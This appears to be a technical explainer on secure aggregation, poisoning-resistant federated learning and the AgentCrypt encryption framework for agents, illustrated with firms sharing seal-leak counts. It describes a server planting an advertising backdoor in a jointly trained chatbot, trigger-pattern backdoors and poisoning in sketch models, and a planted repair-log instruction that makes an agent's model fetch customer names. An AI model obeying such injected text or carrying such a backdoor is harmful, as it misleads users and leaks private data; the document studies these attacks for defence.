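Updates contain decimals and negative numbers, so the software first limits their size and converts them to whole numbers in a fixed range.

### Repairing a dropout

If Elm's connection fails before it sends its number, the server has only 60 and 37. They add up to 97, but Alder and Cedar had 12 leaks between them. The total is 85 too high because Elm's masks of 35 and 50 no longer cancel.

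The parties prepare for this by giving each other shares of their secrets. In Shamir's secret sharing, any *t* shares are enough to recover a secret, but *t* − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. For *t* = 2, the software draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the secret and gives each party one point on it. Two points determine the line, but a single point fits every possible secret. Larger thresholds use curves. The server can use Alder's and Cedar's shares to recover Elm's masks and compute 97 − 85 = 12.

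Suppose Elm's message was only late. When 26 arrives, the server already knows the masks, so it computes 26 + 85 = 111 and learns that Elm had 11 leaks. A dishonest server could arrange this by claiming Elm had dropped out.

Each party therefore adds a personal mask as well and distributes shares of it. If Elm's personal mask is 40, Elm sends 66 instead of 26. A server that has recovered the pairwise masks then gets 51, and it cannot work out the 11 unless it also knows the 40.

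The server needs the personal masks of the parties that stayed, since these don't cancel. For each party, it may ask for only one kind of share, either the pairwise kind if the party dropped out or the personal kind if its number arrived. Honest agents never hand over both kinds for the same party, because the server could then remove every mask from that party's number.

Real masks are as long as the update, which may have millions of entries, so the parties exchange short secrets and expand them with a pseudorandom generator, *G*. Party *u* sends

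*y*ᵤ = *x*ᵤ + *G*(*b*ᵤ) + Σ *G*(*s*ᵤᵥ) − Σ *G*(*s*ᵤᵥ) (mod *R*)

Here *b*ᵤ is the seed of the personal mask and *s*ᵤᵥ is the seed that *u* shares with party *v*. The first sum covers the parties after *u* in an agreed order and the second covers those before it. Each pair derives its seed by Diffie-Hellman key agreement, in which two parties exchange public keys and compute the same secret from them.

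This step makes the secrecy depend on the key agreement, which used elliptic curves in the 2017 prototype. If the recently reported weaknesses in that cryptography let an attacker recover the seeds, a server that kept its old traffic could unmask past contributions.

### Conditions of the guarantee

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that the server learns nothing about the honest parties' numbers beyond their sum, even if it breaks the protocol and colludes with some of the other parties. The proof requires that enough parties are honest and that they agree on who has dropped out.

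A dishonest server might tell Alder that Elm has left and tell Cedar that Elm is still there, hoping to collect more secrets than it should. To prevent this, each party signs the list of survivors that it received and releases its shares only after seeing *t* signatures on the same list. Suppose that *c* of the *n* parties collude with the server. Honest parties sign one list each, but colluders can sign two, so there are at most *n* + *c* signatures. Two different lists can't both get *t* signatures if

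2*t* > *n* + *c*.

The protocol stops without a result if fewer than *t* parties remain. The threshold *t* has to be more than half the parties if none collude, and more than two thirds to withstand collusion by just under a third.

Colluders can always subtract their own numbers from the total. If Elm tells Birch that it had 11 leaks, Birch can work out that Alder and Cedar had 12 together. If Cedar also joins in, Birch can work out Alder's figure. The server could also mount a Sybil attack, inventing the other participants to collect all of a victim's shares. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore require a trusted register that ties each public key to a real party.

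Secure aggregation does not guarantee that the total is correct. A party can send double its real figure, and the masks will hide that the figure is false. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) treats "aggregate integrity" as a separate property, which means that neither the server nor a group of malicious parties can distort the result significantly. Achieving it requires extra checks on both the server and the contributions. A system called PRoVeFL checks the contributions without revealing them.

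The protocol already took fairly little computation in 2017. With 500 parties each contributing 100,000 numbers, each party computed for 0.85 seconds and the server for 2 seconds. When 10 percent of the parties dropped out, the server needed 62 seconds because it had to regenerate the masks between each missing party and every remaining party.

### What the total gives away

The sum itself can reveal private data. If only Alder and Cedar took part and Birch told them the total, each could subtract its own figure and find the other's. A total of zero would also show that no firm had any leaks.

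More participants help. Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured the leak as mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For one round of a simple training method, they proved that the total reveals at most

(*d* / 2) log(*N* / (*N* − 1)) + *Cd* / ((*N* − 1)*B*)

about one party's update. *N* is the number of parties, *B* is the number of records each party uses in the round, *d* measures how many independent directions the updates vary in, and *C* is a constant. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*. In one test on small photographs, the leak fell below 5 percent of the information in a batch of training data when there were 20 parties. It grew with the number of rounds.

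The proof assumes that all parties draw their data from the same distribution, which isn't true of a pump maker and a seal maker. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) adds that mutual information measures only the average leak and gives no guarantee for the worst case. If Elm is the only firm that uses a certain seal, only Elm's data changes the model's number for that seal, however many other firms take part.

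Repeated rounds can undo the protection completely. So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, point out that a server can compare the totals of rounds with different participants. If the total is 23 with all three firms and 12 in a round without Elm, Elm's figure is 11, provided that the others' figures haven't changed. Leaving out a different firm each time also works, although no round has fewer than two participants:

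- Alder + Cedar = 12
- Cedar + Elm = 18
- Alder + Elm = 16

Adding the first and last totals and subtracting the middle one gives twice Alder's figure, or 10.

So and colleagues showed that if the server picks participants at random, it can very probably work out every party's update after about as many rounds as there are parties. This assumes the worst case, in which updates stay the same from round to round, but real updates come close to that once a model has nearly finished learning. They propose choosing participants so that no combination of totals isolates fewer than a set number of parties. Raising that minimum leaves fewer participants per round, which slows training. The three pump makers could instead cancel any round in which one of them is missing.

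### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a result by adding random noise to it. Let *M* be the noisy calculation, and let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ only in one party's data. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

With a small ε and a tiny δ, any given result is almost equally likely whatever that one party contributed. The guarantee also holds against someone who knows everyone else's data.

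The added noise makes totals less accurate, especially for small groups. Suppose each firm has at most 20 leaks a month and the firms choose ε = 0.5. The standard method for counts adds noise with an average size of 20 / 0.5 = 40, which makes a total of 23 useless. The same noise would hardly matter in a total of 5,000 from several hundred firms.

Secure aggregation reduces the noise a group needs to add. If the server could see each contribution, every party would have to hide its own number with the full amount of noise, and among 100 parties the error in the total would be ten times as large as necessary. When the server sees only the sum, each party can add a small share of the noise. If some parties leave out their share, the total may have too little noise.

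*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) combines the two methods differently. Each party adds noise to its update, splits the result into random-looking pieces and sends them to several servers. Each server adds up the pieces it receives, and a final server combines these sums. Compromising a single server reveals nothing about any one update. Wei and colleagues report much better accuracy than with noise alone.

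Each additional round reduces privacy. If each of 100 rounds has ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak. Wei and colleagues use a tighter calculation, called advanced composition, which would lower the total to about 5.9 with an added δ of 10⁻⁵, but the protection would still be weak.

### An aggregator that plants advertisements

Secure aggregation restricts what the server can see, but the server still controls the finished model. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed how a server could abuse both the total and this control. In their scenario, several institutions together train a chatbot that answers medical, legal or mental-health questions. The company that runs the server secretly works for an advertiser and wants to give the chatbot a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a trigger.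 The chatbot would recommend "David's Clinic" whenever a user adds "Can you suggest a clinic?" and behave normally otherwise.

The attack has three steps:

1. The server analyses the updates to find words that probably occurred in the private training data. It does this by checking which words' numerical codes best fit the pattern of changes in the model's first layer.
2. It gives the unordered words to another language model, which writes plausible questions and answers from them, with and without the advertisement.
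3. Just before release, it trains the finished model on these examples.

Zhu and colleagues first ran the attack with access to each party's update. They then repeated it with access only to the totals, as under secure aggregation, using four parties in one test and six in another. The advertisement appeared in 98 to 100 percent of answers to questions containing the trigger.

That success rate doesn't by itself show that the totals leaked anything, because the backdoor also worked 93 percent of the time in an earlier test, when the server used invented examples that weren't based on the updates. But those examples lowered the chatbot's average score on ordinary questions from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10, so users might have noticed. With examples based on the totals, the scores stayed within 0.4 points of the clean model's. The totals had evidently revealed enough about the private data for the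 server to hide its tampering.

The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and a total over hundreds of parties would probably reveal less. But planting the backdoor requires only control of the final model, which masks don't restrict, however many parties take part.

Adding noise didn't stop the attack either. The most noise that still allowed stable training cut the chatbot's score from 7.7 to 3.7 even without an attack, and the backdoor worked every time at that noise level. Zhu and colleagues consider this too little noise to count as a practical differential-privacy defence.

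The parties can look for tampering themselves by checking the size of the final update. The poisoned one was 2.4 to 2.9 times as large as normal, although a careful attacker could keep it smaller. They can also weaken the backdoor by training the model further on their own clean data, which lowered its success rate from 95 to 80 percent after 20 steps and to 8 percent after 100. A more reliable defense would be for each party to receive the total, verify it and update the model itself, so that the server cannot retrain it. Zhu and colleagues mention a protocol, ELSA, that verifies the aggregation, but they expect such cryptography to add a large overhead for models with billions of parameters.

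### A current system for brain recordings

In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) built a system in which hospitals jointly train a model to tell normal EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) from abnormal ones. Each hospital shares masks with only a few neighbours. With 40 hospitals, each has 9 neighbours, and any 5 of them can make the repair if that hospital drops out.

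A stricter version protects against a dishonest server. The server must commit to one list of public keys by publishing a hash, and each hospital checks its neighbours' keys against that hash. Hospitals also sign statements about whose data the round includes. They release their shares only after enough neighbours have confirmed these statements, and they stop if the server lists the same hospital as both present and missing. This protection still depends on the keys having been registered honestly at the start.

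An optional notary helps the hospitals verify the server's total. The notary publishes random multipliers, *r*. Each hospital multiplies the entries of its update *z* by them, adds up the products and sends the result, called a tag, to the notary, which adds up the tags. If the server's total is right, multiplying its entries by *r* and adding up the products gives the sum of the tags.

With a single multiplier of 3, the pump makers' tags would be 15, 21 and 33, which add up to 69, the same as 3 × 23. If Birch announced a total of 25, the check would fail. But the notary could divide Alder's tag by 3 to learn Alder's figure, so the method suits only long updates. The hospitals' updates have 60,034 entries, and the five tags each hospital sends reveal only a little about its update.

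The server also sees the multipliers before it announces the total, so it can look for a false total that passes the check. If the multipliers are 3 and 4, for example, raising the first entry by 4 and lowering the second by 3 leaves the tag unchanged. The notary relies on the server for the list of hospitals that took part, so the server can drop a hospital from both the list and the total without failing the check. For these reasons, Rajabi and Toorani call the method a lightweight consistency check.

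They tested the versions on one computer that simulated all the hospitals. The table gives the totals for 100 rounds with 40 hospitals, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Aggregation time (seconds) | Protocol traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 protocol | 179 | 1.1 |
| Few neighbours, server follows the rules | 25 | 1.0 |
| Few neighbours, dishonest server | 48 | 1.1 |
| Few neighbours, server follows the rules, notary | 98 | 2.0 |
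| Few neighbours, dishonest server, notary | 121 | 2.1 |

Whole training runs took 56 to 61 percent longer with secure aggregation than without it. Rajabi and Toorani didn't keep accuracy figures for ordinary training, so the tests can't show whether the protection made the model less accurate. The masks cancel exactly, but limiting and rounding the updates could affect accuracy.

The researchers didn't simulate dropouts or attacks, so the repair mechanism and the checks on the server haven't been tested in the situations they were designed for. The system also has no differential privacy and no defence against hospitals that send poisoned updates.

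### What agents can usefully add up

Agents can use secure aggregation when they need a sum or an average, as with model updates or shared statistics. Each pump maker's agent could send a list of the number of leaks from each batch of seals. The totals would show Birch which batches leak most without revealing any customer's repair records, and this is most of what Alder and Birch wanted to know. But if Alder's agent counts a leak under batch 4417 instead of 4471, the total will include the error, and nobody can find it by comparing the firms' lists.

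Agents could also rate tools or other agents this way, with the server learning only the average. But secrecy makes fake ratings harder to detect, because the server can't see that a hundred new accounts all gave the same score.

Secure aggregation doesn't suit messages in prose. Software can turn sentences into numbers, but adding the numbers for two sentences doesn't produce a readable sentence. The recipient can read a message only if one party sends it and all the others send zeros. This arrangement, called a dining cryptographers network, hides who sent the message. The recipient still sees the full text, so an attacker could use the network to send an agent an injected instruction that nobody can trace. Agents that need to search or compare hidden data require more general encrypted computation, such as the kind AgentCrypt offers.

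## PRoVeFL: checking hidden contributions for poison

A poison filter has to compare contributions, but secure aggregation hides them. Suppose Elm wants a refund from Birch and reports 61 leaks instead of 11. With the same masks as before, Elm's agent computes 61 − 35 − 50 = −24, which is 76 modulo 100, and sends 76. Birch's server adds 60, 37 and 76 and gets 173, or 73 modulo 100. The true total is 23, but nothing looks wrong, because 76 is no more suspicious than the 26 that Elm's agent would have sent for 11 leaks.

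In federated learning, one party can distort the joint model in the same way. If the server averages 100 updates, an attacker can shift the average by a given amount by adding 100 times that amount to its own update.

### Rules that limit a bad contribution

Robust aggregation combines contributions so that a few malicious ones have limited effect. The simplest rule limits each update's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

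Suppose 100 parties send updates with a length of at most 1. If an attacker replaces one honest update *x* with *x*′, the average changes by (*x*′ − *x*) / 100. The length of that change is at most

(‖*x*′‖ + ‖*x*‖) / 100 ≤ (1 + 1) / 100 = 0.02.

Replacing ten updates can therefore move the average by at most 0.2. In general, *k* attackers among *N* parties with a length limit of *B* can move it by at most 2*kB* / *N*. This bound applies to a single round, so attackers who push in the same direction every round can do more damage over time.

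Other rules compare the contributions with each other or with a reference:

- The median takes the middle value of each entry. For 5, 7 and 61 it is 7, and it would still be 7 if Elm had reported 1,000.
- The trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values of each entry and averages the rest, where *f* is the largest number of attackers expected.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of parties. It then uses only the update with the smallest sum.
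- FLTrust compares every update with a reference that the server computes from a small set of clean data. An update gets more weight the closer its direction is to the reference, and none if it points the opposite way. The server also scales all updates to the reference's length.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum treat unusual values as suspect, even when those values are important. If Elm really had 61 leaks because it received a bad batch, the median would discard the figure Birch most needs.

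Poison that looks ordinary can also get through. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe attackers who start from the average of the honest updates and add a small deviation. The poisoned update stays close to the honest ones and may look more typical than some of them. Several attackers can add the same deviation, which then doesn't average out as the random differences between honest updates do.

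### How the poisoned data is spread

The number of attackers can matter less than which data they hold. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this in *Federated Art Chase* with ten parties that jointly adjusted the last layer of a model for recognising sketches. The malicious parties labelled all their circles as doughnuts and otherwise followed the protocol. The table shows the results after 50 rounds.

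| Malicious parties | Share of all circles relabelled (%) | Circles misread, ordinary average (%) | Circles misread, FLTrust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 64.3 | 12.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 97.8 | 97.8 |

Three parties did damage because they held most of the circles, while a different group of five held few and had no effect. Similarly, if Alder bought nearly all the seals in batch 4417, it alone could corrupt what the pump makers' model learns about that batch.

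The researchers also tested a backdoor attack. Malicious parties added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training sketches and labelled those sketches as doughnuts. With three malicious parties, the finished model misread 21.9 percent of other sketches as doughnuts when they carried the pattern. This rose to 31.3 percent with five malicious parties and 54.7 percent with ten. Accuracy on ordinary sketches fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would probably have missed the backdoor.

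FLTrust reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1.8 percent with three malicious parties and 4.0 percent with five, although the second figure was still rising when training ended. It gave malicious parties less weight and limited the size of their updates, but never excluded anyone completely. With ten malicious parties it barely helped, because it could only redistribute weight among poisoned updates.

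These results come from single runs, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. The server's clean data also came from the same source as the test sketches, which favours FLTrust. Perifanis and Pavlidis work for a company that makes federated-learning software.

### Comparing updates without reading them

FLTrust has to examine each party's update, which masks would prevent. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *PRoVeFL*, designed a system that applies such rules to encrypted updates. It needs at least two servers and works in five steps:

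1. Set up. The servers create a joint key. Anyone can encrypt with it, but decryption requires every server. They also create a secret multiplier, *r*, and publish it in encrypted form. Each server knows only its own part of *r*.
2. Contribute. Each party divides its update into sections, one per server. It multiplies every entry by the encrypted *r* and sends each server its section. The encryption is homomorphic, which means that software can calculate with the encrypted numbers. The party also publishes a commitment to each entry *u*, computed as *g*ᵘ, where *g* is a public number that depends on *r*.
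3. Compare. The servers calculate what the chosen rule needs, such as the difference between two parties' entries, without decrypting the entries.
4. Check. The servers jointly decrypt these results, which are still multiplied by *r*, and check each other's work against the commitments. If a check fails, an honest server refuses to continue and the round stops.
5. Select. The servers use the masked results to decide which updates or entries to keep, then combine them.

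Suppose the pump makers use the trimmed mean and *r* is 13. The servers see the following differences:

- Alder − Cedar: −2 × 13 = −26
- Cedar − Elm: −54 × 13 = −702
- Alder − Elm: −56 × 13 = −728

The signs show that Alder has the lowest figure and Elm the highest. The servers drop both and keep Cedar's 7, although they never saw the 5 or the 61.

Dividing one commitment by another subtracts the numbers inside, which lets a server check a difference. The public number *g* equals *g*₀ʳ, where *g*₀ is another public number. If *r* is 13, dividing Alder's commitment by Cedar's gives *g*⁵ / *g*⁷ = *g*⁻² = *g*₀⁻²⁶. A server that announced −20 instead of −26 would fail the check.

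Kasyap and colleagues aim to keep updates private and the aggregation correct as long as one server is honest. If each of the four firms ran its own server, no firm would have to trust another's. But any server could then stop the round by refusing to decrypt. A malicious firm could also stop it by publishing a commitment that doesn't match its encrypted figure, because the protocol aborts at the first mismatch.

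The checks verify the servers' arithmetic but not whether the reported figures are true. If Elm reported 6 instead of 11, every check would still pass, and the trimmed mean would be 6 instead of 7.

### What the servers can still work out

PRoVeFL's masks hide less than those used in secure aggregation. PRoVeFL multiplies all the differences by the same number, so the servers can see that the gap between Cedar and Elm is 27 times the gap between Alder and Cedar. The paper's privacy proof treats the decrypted values as indistinguishable from random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement that masking preserves the order, signs and ratios that the rules need.

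A server that colludes with a party may be able to recover *r* by dividing a masked value by the true one. Kasyap and colleagues therefore add a random amount to each masked value, small enough to leave the order unchanged. This hides the exact value of *r*, but an approximate value may be enough.

For example, if *r* is 1,000 and the figures differ by at least 1, the random amounts must stay below 500. Suppose a rule gives the servers masked versions of the figures themselves, and Elm's 61 appears as 61,300. A server that knows Elm's true figure can estimate *r* as about 1,005. If Alder's and Cedar's masked figures are 5,200 and 7,450, the server can divide them by 1,005 to get about 5.2 and 7.4, which reveals that the true figures are 5 and 7. Real multipliers are far larger, but the proportions are the same.

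The commitments appear to be a more serious weakness. Anyone can use the published *g* to compute *g*⁰, *g*¹, *g*² and so on up to *g*⁹⁹ and see which one matches Alder's commitment. PRoVeFL relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which makes it infeasible to recover *u* from *g*ᵘ when *u* is a random number from an enormous range. But an update entry rounded to 32 bits has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. The usual remedy is to mix a fresh random number into each commitment, but PRoVeFL's checks would have to change to allow for it.

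The choice of aggregation rule can also reveal data. Krum outputs one party's complete update, so anyone who receives the result sees that update, however well the system encrypted it earlier.

### How ShieldFL exposed the updates it checked

ShieldFL, an earlier two-server system, used encryption and noise to hide updates while checking them for poison, but Wu and colleagues showed that the check revealed the updates.

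ShieldFL compares each party's update with the previous round's total. The first server adds random noise to the encrypted update and the same noise to the encrypted total. It then helps the second server decrypt both noisy versions. The second server can subtract one from the other, which removes the noise:

(update + noise) − (total + noise) = update − total.

Suppose the pump makers use 8 as their reference figure. The second server would see these values:

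| Firm | Noise | Noisy figure | Noisy reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 40 | 45 | 48 | −3 |
| Cedar | 90 | 97 | 98 | −1 |
| Elm | 15 | 26 | 23 | 3 |

If Elm tells the server that its figure is 11, the server knows that the reference is 8 and can work out that Alder had 5 leaks and Cedar 7. The server doesn't need to break the encryption or depart from the protocol. In ShieldFL, every participant receives the previous total, so a single colluding participant is enough.

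Wu and colleagues argue that using different noise for the update and the total would make the comparison wrong. They may be too pessimistic, because the first server knows both sets of noise and could subtract their effects from the encrypted result. In their fix, the first server multiplies the encrypted update by the encrypted total before adding noise, so the second server sees only masked products and can't subtract one input from the other.

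The repaired system protects updates only if the two servers don't collude. A dishonest server could also falsify the results of the poison check, because the system, unlike PRoVeFL, doesn't verify them.

### PRoVeFL's tests

Kasyap and colleagues tested three rules (Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Up to 40 percent of the parties were malicious. Some used the Trim attack, which crafts updates to make the model less accurate, and others tried to plant a backdoor. Accuracy was about 90 percent without an attack and fell only slightly under attack.

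This result is more convincing for the Trim attack than for the backdoor. Kasyap and colleagues didn't report how often the backdoor worked, and a successful backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, as one did in the sketch experiment.

The cost depends heavily on the rule. The table gives the traffic in gigabytes with two servers and updates of 100,000 entries.

| Parties | Size limit | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
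|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.110 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.132 | 0.824 | 3.220 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 2.257 | 13.030 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.527 | 5.924 | 26.180 |

Each party needed only about 0.2 seconds of computation. The servers' encrypted work for the trimmed mean took 14 seconds with 50 parties and 161 seconds with 100. The paper's claim that PRoVeFL is up to 100 times faster than one earlier system and 10 times faster than another applies only to a simple size limit.

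Kasyap and colleagues give no timings for the checks against the commitments. They say the amount of checking doesn't depend on the number of parties, but their protocol for Krum checks every entry for every pair of parties. 100 parties form 4,950 pairs, so with 100,000 entries the protocol needs 495 million checks. The largest model they tested had 818,000 parameters, so verification could become a major obstacle for language models with billions.

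### Proving that an update is small

Each party can instead prove that its own contribution is within a size limit, as in the early systems RoFL (2021) and EIFFeL (2022). The party commits to its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the limit. The server rejects any party without a valid proof and adds up the remaining hidden contributions.

If the pump makers agreed that nobody could report more than 20 leaks, Elm couldn't produce a valid proof for 61. It could still report 20 instead of 11, which would raise the total from 23 to 32. The proof mathematically guarantees that a figure is within the limit, but it can't show that the figure is true.

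Kasyap and colleagues describe both systems as protecting against malicious parties but not a malicious server. In their comparison, RoFL took 4,742 seconds and used 11.4 gigabytes to enforce a size limit on the model with 818,000 parameters. ELSA, a later two-server system, took 18.1 seconds and used 18.1 gigabytes, while PRoVeFL took about one second and used 0.016 gigabytes. Both later systems need more than one server, at least one of which must be honest, while RoFL works with one.

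### Judging only the total

The server can also leave the updates masked and test the model they produce. Assumpcao and Villas (2025) use the parties' own data for this test in *Fast, Private, and Protected*. Before each round, a group of parties measures the current model's loss, a score that is higher when predictions are worse. If the average loss is more than 25 percent higher than the last approved model's, the server restores the approved model.

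The server can't identify who caused the damage, so it multiplies the reputation of every party in the failed round by 0.85. After a successful round, it multiplies the participants' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Parties with low reputations are less likely to take part in later rounds. Honest parties who shared a round with an attacker can regain their reputations, while the attacker's keeps falling.

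In tests with 12 parties, one attacker sent either random noise or reversed updates. The model still reached about 80 percent accuracy, and the attacker's reputation fell to around 0.05. The trimmed mean did about as well but can't work with masked updates. The tests used artificial data with only ten input features, and Assumpcao and Villas left backdoor attacks for later work. A backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary predictions wouldn't raise the loss, so PRoVeFL would probably miss it.

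The method also depends on the parties reporting their losses honestly. Suppose nine parties test a good model. Eight report a loss of 1, and the ninth, an attacker, reports 10. The average is 2, so the server discards the model and penalises everyone who trained it. The server also favours parties that report high losses when it selects who trains in the next round, which gives an attacker another reason to exaggerate.

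### Filtering inside several TEEs

Code in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can decrypt all the updates and apply a robust rule to them, without the resource-intensive encrypted arithmetic that PRoVeFL needs. The server's operator doesn't see the updates but still controls which ones reach the TEE and can restart it from an old state. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed how an operator could use this control to expose a party's update.

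The operator runs the aggregation with all the updates, restores the earlier state and runs it again with one update withheld. The operator can then work out the withheld update from the two averages, as Birch could find Elm's figure by comparing totals with and without Elm. Rerunning the same round is more exact than comparing different rounds, because the other updates haven't changed.

With an ordinary average, one rerun per party can expose every update. Krum can require far more runs, because each run returns only one party's update. The operator identifies that party by withholding updates one at a time until the result changes.

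DIST-FL prevents such reruns by using 2*f* + 1 servers, each with its own TEE, and tolerates up to *f* dishonest operators. One server leads each round. Before it aggregates, it needs confirmations from *f* + 1 servers, so at least one must be honest. These servers also send it any updates it lacks. The result then goes into a shared log that no single operator can roll back.

The researchers tested what happens when an operator excludes every party with pictures of trucks. With a single TEE, the finished model recognised only 12.5 percent of trucks, compared with 84.0 percent under DIST-FL. Training took about 2,350 seconds instead of 1,210. A version that used cryptography instead of TEEs had reached only 39 percent accuracy when the researchers stopped it after 2,097 seconds.

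Wu, Yang and colleagues didn't test the system against poisoned updates. They leave the defence against poisoning to whichever robust rule runs inside the TEE. They also assume that attackers can't read the TEE's memory, although the TEE.fail researchers extracted secrets from protected memory. Extra servers would make this worse, because every server's TEE can receive and decrypt the parties' updates.

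## AgentCrypt: agents that work on encrypted data

Secure aggregation and PRoVeFL protect lists of numbers, but agents mostly ask each other for records and answers. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan, uses encryption to protect these exchanges. It assumes that an attacker may control everything the language model does. A layer of ordinary code around the model, called the wrapper, encrypts whatever leaves the agent so that only people with permission can read it.

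In AgentCrypt's main example, a human-resources agent asks an assistant agent to send the salary of an employee named Aron to his manager, Alice. The assistant confuses Aron with another employee, Aaron, and fetches Aaron's salary. The software encrypts it for Aaron's manager, so Alice receives a string she can't decrypt. The mistake keeps her from getting Aron's salary but doesn't reveal Aaron's to her.

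### Three levels

| Level | What the responding agent may do | What the other agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send anything | Readable data |
| 2 | Look up records | Encrypted records |
| 3 | Look up records and calculate with them | An encrypted result |

Level 1 is for public information, such as product details. The first version of the paper, from December 2025, counted the levels differently, and Karthikeyan and colleagues had revised the levels and the security definitions by May 2026. The summary on the paper's web page still describes level 3 as fully encrypted computation. In the revised paper, a level-3 agent normally reads the data unencrypted, and the wrapper encrypts only the result. Calculating with data that stays encrypted throughout is an option for especially sensitive records.

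### Keys made from policies

Levels 2 and 3 use identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key, including a phrase such as "Birch quality staff". It has four operations:

1. Setup. A key centre creates a master public key, *mpk*, and a master secret key, *msk*.
2. Extract. For a given text *ID*, the centre computes a private key, *sk* = Extract(*msk*, *ID*), and gives it to whoever is entitled to it.
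3. Encrypt. Anyone can compute a ciphertext *c* = Encrypt(*mpk*, *ID*, *m*) of a message *m*.
4. Decrypt. The holder of the private key recovers *m* = Decrypt(*sk*, *c*).

In AgentCrypt, *ID* is an access policy. Each database cell has one as a tag, and at level 2 the tool that fetches a cell encrypts it under that tag before the model receives it. Column headings and row identifiers stay readable so the model can find the right cell. If Alder used its customers' names as row identifiers, the model could read them.

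Whoever holds *msk* can extract the private key for any policy and so read everything. Neither Alder nor Birch would want the other to hold that key for its records. Each firm could run a key centre for its own data and issue keys to the other firm's staff for the parts they may see.

The tests used Boneh and Franklin's scheme, which relies on elliptic curves, so the recently reported weaknesses might affect it too.

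### An exchange between Alder and Birch

Suppose that Birch's agent wants to know how many pumps with seals from batch 4471 leaked in March. Alder lets its own engineers and Birch's quality staff read batch numbers and leak dates, but only its own engineers may read customers' names. At level 3, the exchange would go like this:

1. Birch's agent sends the question, along with proof that it acts for Birch's quality staff.
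2. Alder's model decides which table and columns it needs and calls the fetch tool.
3. The tool returns the cells, and the wrapper records their tags.
4. The model counts the leaks and drafts the answer, "9".
5. The wrapper works out who may read all the cells that the model has seen. Birch's quality staff may, so it encrypts the answer for them.
6. Birch's agent decrypts the answer with the quality staff's key.

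Other agents can relay the encrypted answer but cannot read it. In Karthikeyan and colleagues' example of a loan application, a credit score passes through three intermediary agents before reaching the one that needs it.

Now suppose that someone has planted a remark in the repair log telling the model to attach the customer list. The model obeys and fetches the names. The people who may read everything it has seen are now

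{Alder's engineers, Birch's quality staff} ∩ {Alder's engineers} = {Alder's engineers}.

Birch's staff are no longer in the set, so the wrapper withholds the reply. The names stay at Alder, but Birch doesn't get the count either.

FIDES combines confidentiality labels by the same rule. AgentCrypt adds encryption, which protects the data even when it reaches an agent whose software ignores labels.

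The intersection rule also stops queries that extract a secret indirectly. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. Her query returns her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and Bob's otherwise. She may read either salary, but which one she gets would tell her something about Charlie's pay. Because the reply depends on Charlie's salary, the intersection rule prevents her from reading it.

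In the paper's main text, the wrapper encrypts such a reply and sends it anyway, but in the formal section the wrapper must block it. Blocking is safer because an unreadable message can still reveal information through its size or timing.

Applied strictly, the rule would block many harmless statistics. A count of leaks at 50 customers depends on 50 records, and perhaps nobody outside Alder is allowed to read them all. AgentCrypt therefore allows pre-approved tools, fixed programs that calculate one kind of result and attach a less restrictive policy to it. Someone at Alder must decide in advance that the result is safe to share.

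### What the security definition says

Karthikeyan and colleagues use simulation-based security, a standard way of defining secrecy in cryptography that compares two worlds. In the real world, the adversary interacts with an agent that can access the whole database, *D*. In the ideal world, the adversary interacts with a simulator that can access the data only through a service that enforces the access rules perfectly. If *I* is the set of entries the adversary may see, the service answers a request for entry *i* with *D*[*i*] if *i* ∈ *I* and with an error otherwise.

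The system is secure if the adversary can't tell the two worlds apart. Anything the adversary sees in the real world could then have been produced from authorised data alone. For example, if Birch received Alder's encrypted customer list without the key, a simulator that had never seen the list could send an encrypted string of zeros of the same length, and Birch couldn't tell the difference.

In the real world, the adversary writes the agent's input and picks the random numbers that determine which words the model produces. This represents a completely fooled model, but the adversary can't change the wrapper. Karthikeyan and colleagues argue that testing sample attacks can't provide this kind of assurance, because a new attack may succeed where those failed.

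The AgentCrypt paper states that all the framework's levels meet the definition, but contains no written-out proof. Level 1 could meet the definition only if everyone were allowed to see all the data. The paper also calls AgentCrypt the first agent framework with formal security guarantees, although the FIDES researchers had proved explicit secrecy earlier in 2025.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

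- Every sensitive cell has a tag, and the tag names the right people.
- The wrapper controls every way out of the agent. A level-3 model holds readable data, so a web tool outside the wrapper could leak it.
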